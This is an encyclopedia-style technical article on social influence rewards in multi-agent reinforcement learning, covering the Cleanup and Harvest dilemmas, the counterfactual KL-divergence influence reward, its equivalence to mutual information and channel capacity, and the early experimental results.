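# Social influence rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

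## Learning agents, shared resources and the coordination problem

A social influence reward is an extra reward that a designer gives an agent during training for changing what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues proposed it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as one way to get both coordination and communication among agents that learn separately. The proposal responds to a recurring problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When every agent learns to maximise its own reward, all of them can end up with less than they could have had.

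### Several learners in one environment

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. Its policy is the rule by which it assigns probabilities to its possible actions in a situation. The environmental reward is whatever the task itself pays, such as one point per apple. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

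$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Jaques and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%, so damage that appears only late in a game counts for very little.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent chooses an action at each step, the combined actions determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent sees only part of the environment, which in the games described below is a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. The standard learner in this work is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a neural network that outputs a policy and an estimate of the expected return. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate.

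The simplest way to train a group is to give each agent such a learner and have it treat the other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) does this deliberately, and notes that one player's learning looks to the other like an environment whose rules keep changing. Suppose agent A learns to wait in a field because apples keep appearing there, and they appear because agent B tends the water supply. If B then learns to stop, A's estimates are wrong, though the rules of the game haven't changed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are fixed, but fails when all the agents are learning at once, as they are during training.

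### Coordination and cooperation

When a phone call drops, the two people can reconnect only if one redials and the other waits. If both redial, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. Neither cares much who does which. This is a coordination problem. Agents coordinate when their actions depend on one another, whether or not anyone benefits.

Cooperation means acting so that the group does better, even when each member is tempted not to. The usual small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets a third of what mutual cooperation would have given them. Both greed (4 beats 3) and fear (1 beats 0) give players a reason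 to defect. In the related Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and a lone defector gets only 3, so only fear remains.

Coordination, in the sense above, can occur without cooperation, and the reverse is also possible. Two robots that keep dodging into each other's path in a corridor are coordinating, since each one's movement depends on the other's, but neither benefits. Two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of what the other does, are cooperating with no dependence between their actions. An influence reward encourages dependence, and whether this leads to cooperation could differ from one game to the next.

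### Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperation is a single move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas it is a property of a whole policy, carried out over many steps and often a matter of degree. They introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is a multi-step game in which the returns from cooperative and defecting policies reproduce the payoff pattern of a social dilemma, where selfish behaviour brings gains at first but leaves everyone worse off.

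Most of the work on influence rewards began with two such five-agent games, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In both, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup the apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies it. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples appear, and at the limit none appear. Each episode starts just past that limit, so nobody earns anything until some agent goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam, which pays nothing. (For the growth rate Hughes and colleagues print a probability of 0.125x, with x the river's saturation. Taken literally, that would make dirty water grow more apples, so x presumably measures how far the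 river is from saturation.)

Harvest has no river. An empty spot regrows an apple at a rate that depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Over a 1,000-step episode, a patch refills many times if agents pick it lightly but never grows back if they strip it bare.

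Agents in both games can also fire a fining beam. When the beam hits, it takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the reward of the agent it hits. Hughes and colleagues deduct the 1 only for a hit, whereas Jaques and colleagues describe it as a penalty for firing.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup spends time cleaning the river, and ten extra apples grow as a result. If the five agents shared them equally, the cleaner would get two, but it will probably get fewer because the other four may be in the field while it is at the river. As long as another agent cleans, an agent earns more by staying among the apples. In Harvest, an agent gets no reward for leaving an apple unpicked, and a neighbour may take it on the next step. The learning rule strengthens whichever behaviour earned more reward, and eating an apple earns a point immediately.

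Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas by building cooperators and defectors for each game. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas, which forced them to cooperate. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then plotted the reward one further player would get by cooperating or defecting, for each number of cooperators among the rest. These plots, known in economics as Schelling diagrams, confirmed that both games are social dilemmas. Jaques and colleagues point out from the same diagrams that even an exploited cooperator gets more reward than it would in a group where more agents defect.

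*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts Cleanup, where only the cleaners make a sacrifice but all agents benefit, with dilemmas of restraint, where every agent faces the same temptation. Harvest is a dilemma of restraint. Both games also require coordination. Agents in Cleanup have to time their cleaning and eating so that the cleaners get some apples too, and agents in Harvest have to spread out over the map. A high collective return (the sum of all agents' environmental rewards over an episode) therefore reflects some mixture of cooperation and coordination, and it can mislead. Jaques and colleagues found that a Harvest group scores very well when one agent fails to learn to collect apples, because the others then have one fewer competitor, and they discarded such runs.

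In 2018, A3C agents trained separately on their own rewards did badly in both games. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models on two new versions of these dilemmas, including one called OpenCleanup, and found that none fully resolved either. One agent's stated reasoning was to free-ride: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

The rules of Cleanup vary between papers, so a return reported in one is a poor guide to returns in another. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the original apple reward and fines, but in one setting makes the cleaning beam fail half the time. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each cleaning shot reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the penalty beam can also remove its target for 25 steps.

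### Why talking does not come for free

An obvious suggestion is to let the agents talk. The simplest way is to give each agent a set of symbols with no built-in meaning and show the symbols it sends to the others. Game theorists call this cheap talk because the messages have no direct effect on payoffs, do not bind the sender, and cannot be verified.

Garrido-Merchán uses a small game to show how communication can help agents and how it can fail. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each equally likely, and a receiver has to name the state. Both earn 1 if the receiver is right. Without messages the receiver guesses, and each earns 0.5 on average. With two symbols and an agreed code, each earns 1. But if the sender emits symbols at random and the receiver ignores them, neither can do better by changing its behavior alone, because the receiver gains nothing by listening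 to noise and the sender gains nothing by sending informative symbols that the receiver ignores. This is called a "babbling" equilibrium. Two learners can settle into it even though their interests coincide completely, and increasing the channel's capacity will not get them out.

Conflicting interests add a second obstacle. Garrido-Merchán works through a theorem that Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982. The state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver does best by naming it exactly, but the sender does best if the receiver overshoots by b, the bias. In equilibrium, the sender can report only which of N intervals contains the number, where N is the largest whole number satisfying 2bN(N−1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 allows only one, so the report carries no information.

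Experiments with learning agents fit this fairly well. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each agent knowing only its own values for them. Selfish agents that could exchange only non-binding symbols reached 75% of the best joint reward, compared with 77% with no channel at all, and their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Agents rewarded for the pair's total reached 99% with the same channel and 95% without it. Selfish agents did negotiate when they could see each other's proposals, which bind the proposer if the other side accepts.

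Cao and colleagues suspected that their design was partly to blame, because their agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a lie. More recent evidence also suggests that the result does not always hold. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which two reinforcement learners passed on substantial information by cheap talk. It also proves that learners with conflicting preferences never settle on a stable language, but finds that their payoffs can be higher than in any equilibrium. It seems safest to say that self-interested learners tend not to make good use of cheap talk, and that some extra push towards informative messages might help, most clearly where the speaker and listener share some interests.

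### Rewards that the task does not pay

Designers can push agents towards a kind of behaviour by adding an intrinsic reward for it, independent of the task's own rewards. Researchers first used intrinsic rewards mainly for single agents in environments where task rewards are rare. A curiosity reward, for instance, rewards an agent for reaching situations that its model of the world predicts badly, so the agent explores even when the task gives no immediate reward.

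Empowerment, another intrinsic reward, is closer to social influence. It pays an agent for being in a position to make a difference. The measure behind it is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The empowerment of a state s is the greatest mutual information that the agent can create between its action A and the state S′ that follows:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

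An agent in an open field with four moves, each leading reliably to a different square, has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The same agent walled in on every side has 0 bits, since every move leaves it where it was. Jaques and colleagues call their influence reward a social form of empowerment, with another agent's action in place of the future state.

Neither definition mentions the task or anyone else's welfare. Jaques and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius designed computer-game opponents to maximise their own empowerment over the player's next state. The opponents mostly stayed close to the player.

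### What the earlier remedies assumed

Hughes and colleagues had already used an intrinsic reward on Cleanup and Harvest. They took the idea of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, from behavioural economics and gave each agent i the reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

where each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, with older ones fading. The α term penalises being behind (envy) and the β term penalises being ahead (guilt). Their best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent two points behind one other and level with the rest would lose 2.5, and an agent two points ahead of everyone would lose 0.1.

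Guilt worked in Cleanup, where the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead is to help grow apples for the others. But it required most of the population to be guilty, and other agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy worked in Harvest, where even one envious agent would fine those that ate too much, although a great deal of reward was lost to fines. In both cases, the formula takes every other agent's reward as an input, and Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe it.

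Rewarding each agent for the group's success has the same requirement. It also brings the lazy agent problem, in which an agent rewarded for other agents' work may learn to do none. Jaques and colleagues tried a version in which each agent received its own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. Collective return rose in both games, but the gains were very unequal. In Cleanup, they found no solution in which collective return exceeded 20 and every agent received some reward.

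The third common approach was central training, in which a single controller has access to all the agents' policies while they learn. This is convenient in a simulator but hard to arrange among, say, self-driving cars from competing manufacturers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the same example to argue against sharing rewards.

Their own work suggests that the first assumption was stronger than necessary. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, applies that prediction to what it sees another agent do and experience, and uses the resulting estimate of the other's reward in a formula such as the one above. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that read the true rewards, though in a version of Harvest the true rewards still gave the highest collective return. The method needs the other agents'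 observations and actions during training, and the main experiments gave every agent the same reward function. In 2018, Jaques and colleagues had avoided the need for other agents' rewards by rewarding an agent for how far its action shifts another agent's policy, which depends on how the others act and not on the rewards they receive.

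## How the influence reward is computed

The agent that receives the influence reward is called the influencer. Its reward at a single step grows with the difference between two versions of another agent's policy. The first is the policy the other agent followed after seeing the influencer's action. The second is an average of the policies the other agent would have followed across all the actions the influencer could have taken. One consequence is that an action earns less reward the more often the influencer takes it.

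### One step of the calculation

Suppose an influencer either moves right or stays, each half of the time. A second agent, the influenced agent, sees this choice and then goes up or down. It goes up with probability 0.9 after a move and 0.1 after a stay. On this step the influencer moves right. The calculation then has five parts:

1. Record the influenced agent's policy given the actual action: up 0.9, down 0.1.
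2. Replace the actual action with a counterfactual action, meaning one that the influencer could have taken in the same situation but did not. Here the only one is staying.
3. Run the influenced agent's policy again with the substituted action and everything else unchanged. This gives up 0.1, down 0.9.
4. Average the policies, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to take the action that leads to it. The result is the marginal policy. Here it is up 0.5, down 0.5.
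5. Measure how far the actual policy departs from the marginal policy.

For the last part Jaques and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In the example, the influencer's reward for moving is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. By symmetry, staying would have earned the same reward.

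In general, the influence reward of agent k at time t is

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a, s_t^j)\,p(\tilde a \mid s_t^j)\Big]$$

where j runs over the agents that k can influence, a is an action and s is an observation. The inner sum runs over every action ã that k might have taken, including the one it did take. None of the substituted actions happens in the game. They exist only in the calculation, which in the basic version needs direct access to the other agent's policy network (a later version replaces this with a learned prediction).

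Jaques and colleagues describe the marginal policy as the policy agent j would have if it did not consider agent k. This is slightly imprecise, because the reward measures only the effect of k's choice of action, not the effect of k's presence. If j freezes whenever k is nearby, whatever k does, then all the policies in the average are the same and the reward is zero, even though k's presence strongly affects j.

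The influencer trains on a weighted sum of the environmental reward e and the influence reward c:

$$r_t^k = \alpha e_t^k + \beta c_t^k$$

Jaques and colleagues found that a weight β of 0.224 worked best in the basic experiment on Harvest. With α at 1, the 0.368 nats in the example would be worth about 0.08 of an apple per step, or about one apple every 12 steps. They raise β gradually, over somewhere between 20 million and 350 million training steps.

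### Why a fixed habit earns nothing

The influencer's own policy supplies the weights in the average, so the same action in the same situation can earn very different amounts. Keeping the influenced agent's responses as above and changing only how often the influencer moves gives these rewards, in nats:

| How often the influencer moves | Marginal probability of "up" | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
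|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.238 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.687 | 0.157 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 1.758 (never taken) | 0 |

When the influencer moves only 10% of the time, the influenced agent usually goes down, so a move shifts that agent's policy far from its marginal policy and earns the influencer 1.238. Because moves are rare, the average reward is only 0.146. If the influencer always moves, the influenced agent's actual policy equals its marginal policy and the reward is zero, even though that agent would still respond if the influencer acted differently.

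The marginal policy includes the actual policy with a weight of p, the probability of the action taken, so the reward for that action is at most ln(1/p). This limit is 2.30 nats for an action taken 10% of the time and 0.69 nats for one taken half the time. Averaged over actions, the limit is the entropy of the influencer's policy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If an agent in Cleanup cleans the river on every step so that the others can stay in the field, p is 1 and the agent receives no influence reward for cleaning.

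### Ruling out common causes

Two agents' actions can be correlated even when neither agent influences the other. Suppose an apple appears on half of all steps, and agent k moves right exactly when the apple appears. Agent j sees the apple but not agent k, and goes up with probability 0.9 when the apple is there and 0.1 when it is not. Counting how often the actions occur together would give the same 0.9 and 0.1 as in the first example, and therefore the same 0.368 nats. But k has no influence on j, since the apple causes both actions.

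The counterfactual calculation avoids this error by holding fixed everything else that enters j's policy. That means j's observation, and also its memory, because a common cause can lie in the past (both agents may have seen an apple ten steps ago and still be walking towards it). The agents' networks contain an LSTM, a component that carries an internal state u from one step to the next. Jaques and colleagues therefore give a more exact version of the formula:

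$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j, u_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j, u_t^j)\big]$$

If we replace k's move with a stay but keep the apple in view and j's memory unchanged, j's policy remains at 0.9, so the reward is correctly zero.

In a causal diagram of this setup, arrows run from the state of the world to each agent's observation, from each agent's observation and memory to its action, and from k's action to j's action. Fixing j's observation and memory leaves the direct arrow from k's action as the only route to j's action. Counterfactual questions are often hard because some relevant variables are hidden and have to be inferred. Here none are hidden, because the designer built the networks and can store every input.

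Measuring influence in one situation at a time also reveals influence that would cancel out if situations were pooled. Suppose j copies k in half of all situations and does the opposite in the other half. The pooled data would show no relation between their actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point in *Empowerment* about an agent's influence on its surroundings: average influence computed state by state is at least as large as influence computed without knowing the state, and can be positive when the latter is zero.

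A causal diagram must not contain a loop. If agents k and j each based their action on the other's within the same step, neither could choose first. In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which all act first, and influenced agents, which see those actions and then choose. No agent can be both, and a group of five can have one to four influencers.

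The later versions by Jaques and colleagues measure the effect of k's action, or of a message from k, on what j does at the next step, so that every agent can influence every other. For actions, the calculation must now fix what k's choice depended on, rather than j's next observation. If k eats an apple, the apple is missing from j's next view and j may go elsewhere, so fixing that view would remove part of the influence. Jaques and colleagues state that fixing k's observation alone would be enough. Since an LSTM agent's choice also depends on its memory, fixing both seems safer, and their predictive model does take both as inputs. Unlike the basic version, which counts only the effect of seeing the action, this version also counts physical effects, such as blocking a corridor or emptying a patch of apples.

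The weights in the average are also somewhat ambiguous. The printed formula uses the probability of each of k's actions given what j observes. One version of the supporting proof does the same, while another conditions on all the relevant observations and memories, which would include k's own. The difference matters for an influencer that signals what it sees. Suppose k can see a field that j cannot, and apples are there half the time. k moves right when they are there and stays put when they are not. Given only what j observes, the two actions are equally likely, so k receives 0.368 on every step. Given what k observes, its action is certain, so j's marginal policy equals its actual one and k receives nothing. With these weights, a signaller is rewarded only to the extent that its behaviour remains random. Jaques and colleagues train with an extra reward for entropy, which helps to keep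 some randomness in every policy.

### The average reward is mutual information

Jaques and colleagues show that the expected influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Write z for everything that the calculation holds fixed. The mutual information between k's action and j's action is by definition

$$I(A^k; A^j \mid z) = \sum_{a^k,\,a^j} p(a^k, a^j \mid z)\,\Big[\ln p(a^k, a^j \mid z) - \ln p(a^k \mid z) - \ln p(a^j \mid z)\Big]$$

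The probability that both actions occur is the probability of k's action times the probability of j's action given k's. After this substitution the terms in ln p(aᵏ | z) cancel, the other two logarithms combine into one, and the sum separates into two parts:

$$I(A^k; A^j \mid z) = \sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid z) \underbrace{\sum_{a^j} p(a^j \mid a^k, z)\,\ln \frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)}}_{\text{influence reward for } a^k}$$

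The inner sum is the KL divergence between j's actual and marginal policies, which is the influence reward for k's action. The outer sum weights each reward by how often k takes that action, so the whole expression is the average influence reward.

In the example where the influencer moves 10% of the time, an observer who doesn't know its action has 0.471 nats of uncertainty about whether the other agent will go up. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.146 nats, equals the average reward.

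The proof requires the weights in the marginal policy to match the actual frequencies of k's actions. It also covers only one influenced agent at a time. With several influenced agents, the reward is the sum of the separate mutual informations, so an influencer copied by two agents receives twice the reward it would from one, even though the second agent's action adds no information about the influencer's.

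Rewarding the influencer with the average, which is the mutual information, would not show it which action was more influential, because the average is the same whichever action it took. In the 10% case, it would receive 0.146 for either moving or staying, whereas the reward for the specific action is 1.238 for moving and 0.025 for staying. Jaques and colleagues give this as their reason for using the action-specific reward, and add that whether a trained policy comes to maximise mutual information depends on how the learning goes.

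### Where the influencer settles

We can work out exactly what the influencer will learn to do in a simplified case where it receives only the influence reward, the influenced agent's responses never change, and there is just one step. If qᵢ is the probability that the influencer takes action i and Dᵢ is the reward for that action, the average reward is I = Σ qᵢDᵢ.

Taking an action more often has two effects on this average. The influencer collects Dᵢ more often, but the marginal policy also shifts, which changes the reward for every action. An ordinary reinforcement learner takes account only of the first effect, since it treats rewards as given. One might expect it to go wrong as a result. Differentiating gives

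$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial q_i} = D_i - 1$$

so the second effect contributes −1 for every action. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, any increase in one comes with an equal decrease in the others, and these terms cancel. The learner climbs the mutual information even though it ignores its own effect on the marginal policy.

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the corresponding result for a related reward over many steps. This reward measures one agent's influence on another's next state, whereas Jaques and colleagues use the next action. The gradient of the mutual information includes a term from the changing marginal distribution, and Wang and colleagues show that this term is zero.

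As long as one action earns more reward than another, the influencer takes it more often, which tends to make it less surprising and reduce its reward. This stops when every action in use earns the same reward and no unused action would earn more. The same condition appears in the theory of noisy communication channels. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) gives it as necessary and sufficient for the sender's choice of symbols to achieve the channel's capacity, the greatest possible mutual information between input and output. The reward shared by the actions in use then equals the capacity. In the worked example, this happens when the influencer moves half the time, and the capacity is 0.368 nats.

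Two of the channels that Nakagawa and colleagues analyse show what happens with three actions. Read each row as the influenced agent's policy after one of the influencer's actions:

| Influencer's action | Policy in the first case | Policy in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |

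In the first case, the best mix uses the three actions 43%, 43% and 14% of the time, and each gives a reward of about 0.32 nats. In the second case, the third action has a weaker effect, and the best mix never uses it. Actions 1 and 2 each give 0.31 nats, while the third would give only 0.15. An agent trained on influence alone would stop using the third action, however useful it might be for the task.

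The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute capacity, also works much like a learner. In each round, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that action's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the influencer starts out moving 10% of the time, this rises to 27%, 41% and 47% over the first three rounds and approaches 50%. *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (2023) proves that these rounds are identical to the steps of mirror descent, a version of gradient descent suited to probabilities. A neural network's gradient updates take a different path, but in this simple case they follow the gradient of the same objective.

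In the simplified case, an influencer that has finished learning earns exactly its one-step empowerment over the other agent. Empowerment is a maximum of mutual information, which makes it a channel capacity, and Salge and colleagues define it that way. They require that the agent's action and its result have no common cause and that the result does not influence the action. Here, the conditioning and the order of moves meet these requirements. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead gives agents empowerment over their own future states, but suggests that applying it to influence over others would bring the two approaches closer together.

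Empowerment and the influence reward still lead agents to behave differently. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures potential influence. An agent that seeks it goes to places where its actions could make a difference, but need not take those actions. An agent receives the influence reward only for influence it exercises, so it has to keep varying its behaviour to receive the reward.

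The influencer may have more than one best policy. If turning left and turning right have the same effect on the other agent, the influencer can divide its time between them in any proportion. But *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (2016) notes that the distribution of outputs at capacity is always unique. All of the influencer's best policies therefore produce the same marginal policy in the influenced agent.

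Several things could prevent a real influencer from reaching this point. Its policy may already be fixed. An influencer that always moves would earn 1.758 for staying, but it never stays, so it never learns this. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has the same weakness because it updates probabilities by multiplication, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) equates the point where the algorithm stops changing with the conditions for a maximum, which is correct as long as no useful action started with zero probability. Over many steps, an influencer may also accept less influence now to reach a position where it will have more later, and the environmental reward encourages other behaviour. Perhaps most importantly, the influenced agent is learning too. If it learns that the influencer's actions don't indicate where the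 apples are, it may stop responding to them, and the capacity then falls towards zero.

### Other ways to measure the shift

Jaques and colleagues also tried replacing the KL divergence with other measures. Pointwise mutual information uses only the action that the influenced agent happened to take:

$$\text{pmi}(a^k; a^j \mid z) = \ln \frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)}$$

With the pointwise reward, an influencer that moves right in the first example gets 0.588 if the other agent then goes up and −1.609 if it goes down. The average is again 0.368, so the mutual-information result still holds, but the reward for a single step has a standard deviation of 0.66. The KL version averages over the other agent's possible responses, so it doesn't have this noise. Wang and colleagues also use a pointwise reward.

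The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which limits the reward for a rare action. When the influencer moves 10% of the time, the reward for moving falls from 1.238 to 0.292. The average reward is 0.035, well below the mutual information of 0.146, so the proof above does not apply to this version.

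Jaques and colleagues report that the influence reward is robust to the choice of measure, and their best settings use different ones. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence for the basic version in Cleanup, pointwise mutual information for the basic version in Harvest, and KL divergence for the versions with messages and with predictive models. Their best basic agents in Cleanup were therefore not, strictly speaking, maximising mutual information. In that setting, both the influencer and the agents it influenced received the influence reward.

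*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) extends this last idea with one reward for influencing the other agent and another for being influenced by it. It estimates mutual information from recent behaviour and uses no counterfactual actions. Each agent records the last 20 four-step chunks of play and counts how often its own behaviours and the other agent's occur together. The reward for being influenced is the mutual information over all 20 chunks minus that over the first 15, so the agent is rewarded for a recent increase. An agent can compute this without access to any agent's policy. But these counts alone cannot distinguish influence from a common cause, as the apple example showed.

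### Does influence make learning less noisy?

Jaques and colleagues also argue that the influence reward can reduce the variance of the policy gradient, a learning agent's estimate from sampled play of how it should change its policy. This estimate gets noisier as the number of agents grows. They reason that influence makes the agents' actions depend on one another, and that the variance of the gradient given another agent's action is less than or equal to the variance without it. They report no measurements of gradient variance.

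The inequality comes from the law of total variance. For any quantity G and any variable A,

$$\text{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(G \mid A)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G \mid A])$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so on average the variance given A cannot exceed the total. The worked example shows how this might help. Suppose the influencer moves half the time and gets one apple whenever the other agent goes up. The variance of its reward is 0.25 overall and 0.09 given its own action. The remaining 0.16 comes from the difference between moving and staying, which is what the influencer needs to learn. If the other agent instead went up half the time regardless of the influencer's action, all 0.25 would be noise.

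However, this does not prove the claim. The law holds for any variable A, whether or not any agent receives an influence reward. It also compares two descriptions of the same group of agents, while the claim is about groups trained differently. For example, if the other agent would have gone up every time without the influence reward, the influencer's reward would have had no variance, and influence would have raised the variance given the influencer's action from 0 to 0.09.

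When agents learn from a shared total reward, dependence between them can add noise. If two agents each find an apple half the time, the variance of their total is 0.5 when their results are independent and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats the other agents' contributions as noise in each agent's gradient. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) applies the law of total variance to the joint advantage (how much better the agents' combined action is than expected), one agent at a time, and each additional agent adds a non-negative term.

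*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points more directly against the claim that more dependence between agents generally means less variance. It reduces variance by leaving out of an agent's gradient the returns of agents that its actions do not affect, and the upper bound on the reduction grows with the number of agents left out. An influence reward encourages agents to affect one another, so fewer agents could be left out. These analyses concern teams with a common objective and do not settle what happens among self-interested agents in Cleanup or Harvest.

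The influence reward also adds some variance. When the influencer in the example moves 10% of the time, its influence reward has a mean of 0.146 and a standard deviation of 0.36, before multiplying by β. In the simplified case, this variance disappears once the influencer reaches capacity, because every action it uses then earns the same influence reward. The pointwise version still has variance at capacity.

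The claim seems more defensible if it is limited to the effect of seeing another agent's action. In the basic set-up, the influenced agent sees the influencer's action before choosing its own. If it also uses that action to estimate its expected return, the estimate will be more accurate, and subtracting it from the return will remove some of the noise. But this benefit comes from seeing the action, so agents that see one another's actions should get it even without an influence reward. Testing whether the reward itself adds anything would require comparing gradient variance in such agents with and without the reward.

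## Rewarding influential actions: the experiments

The influence formula does not include apples, so only experiments can show whether agents trained with it collect more of them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested three forms of the influence reward on Cleanup and Harvest in *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL*, the first version of their paper. In the basic form, influencers can query the other agents' actual policies. In the learned-model form, each agent predicts how the others will respond. The third form rewards influence through messages and is covered in its own section below.

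### Some agents move first

Each group has five agents with separate networks. Each network has a convolutional layer that processes the picture of the agent's surroundings, two further layers of 32 units each, and an LSTM with 128 cells. In the basic version, the one to four influencers act first, and the other agents receive the influencers' actions as an extra input, even when an influencer is out of sight.

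Suppose A and B are influencers and C is not. C receives both of their actions. The calculation of A's influence on C holds B's action fixed, along with C's observation and memory. Otherwise, A could earn a reward for what B did whenever the two tend to act alike.

The influence weight β rises linearly during training. In the best runs, it reached its full value after 140 million of the 300 million steps. Because the influence reward is weaker until then, these agents' scores can start to improve slightly later than those of other agents. Jaques and colleagues chose these and other settings by random search, and ran the best setting for each method with five random seeds. The best group had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

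Final collective return was a little more than double that of ordinary A3C agents, at 190 against 89 in Cleanup and 1,073 against 485 in Harvest. But the influenced agents in these groups also knew what others were about to do, which the A3C agents did not. That information can help an agent plan better even if no one is rewarded for influencing it.

Agents in a control group had the same network and the same view of one another's actions, but β was zero, so they received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped by itself, and adding the influence reward eventually led to a significantly higher collective return in both games. This is the best evidence that the reward itself helped. Jaques and colleagues plot the control's learning curves but leave it out of their table of final scores, so the comparison of 190 with 89 includes the benefit of seeing the actions and overstates the reward's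 contribution.

The control also differed from the influence group in settings other than the reward, because the random search picked the best settings for each separately. In Cleanup, the control did best with three agents moving first, and the influence group with one. In both games, the control's entropy bonus (the extra reward for unpredictable behaviour) was about seven times as large. Perhaps the influence agents needed a smaller bonus because the influence reward already encourages varied behaviour. Comparing each method at its best is fair, but it doesn't show that the influence reward caused the whole difference in results.

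### An influencer that signalled by moving

To find out how influence helped, Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one from Cleanup, the group's only influencer stays in place and repeatedly turns left while it waits for apples to grow, whereas the other agents wander about. When an apple appears, the influencer moves right to get it, then stops again. It gets around the map using only these two moves.

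On step 49, the influencer moves right, towards an apple that a second agent cannot see. Since the influencer moves only when there are apples, the second agent can infer that one is there, and its policy shifts sharply. At another moment of high influence, the influencer turns left while a third agent is cleaning the river, too far away to see whether its work has produced apples. The influencer would have moved right if apples had appeared, so the cleaner can infer that there are none yet.

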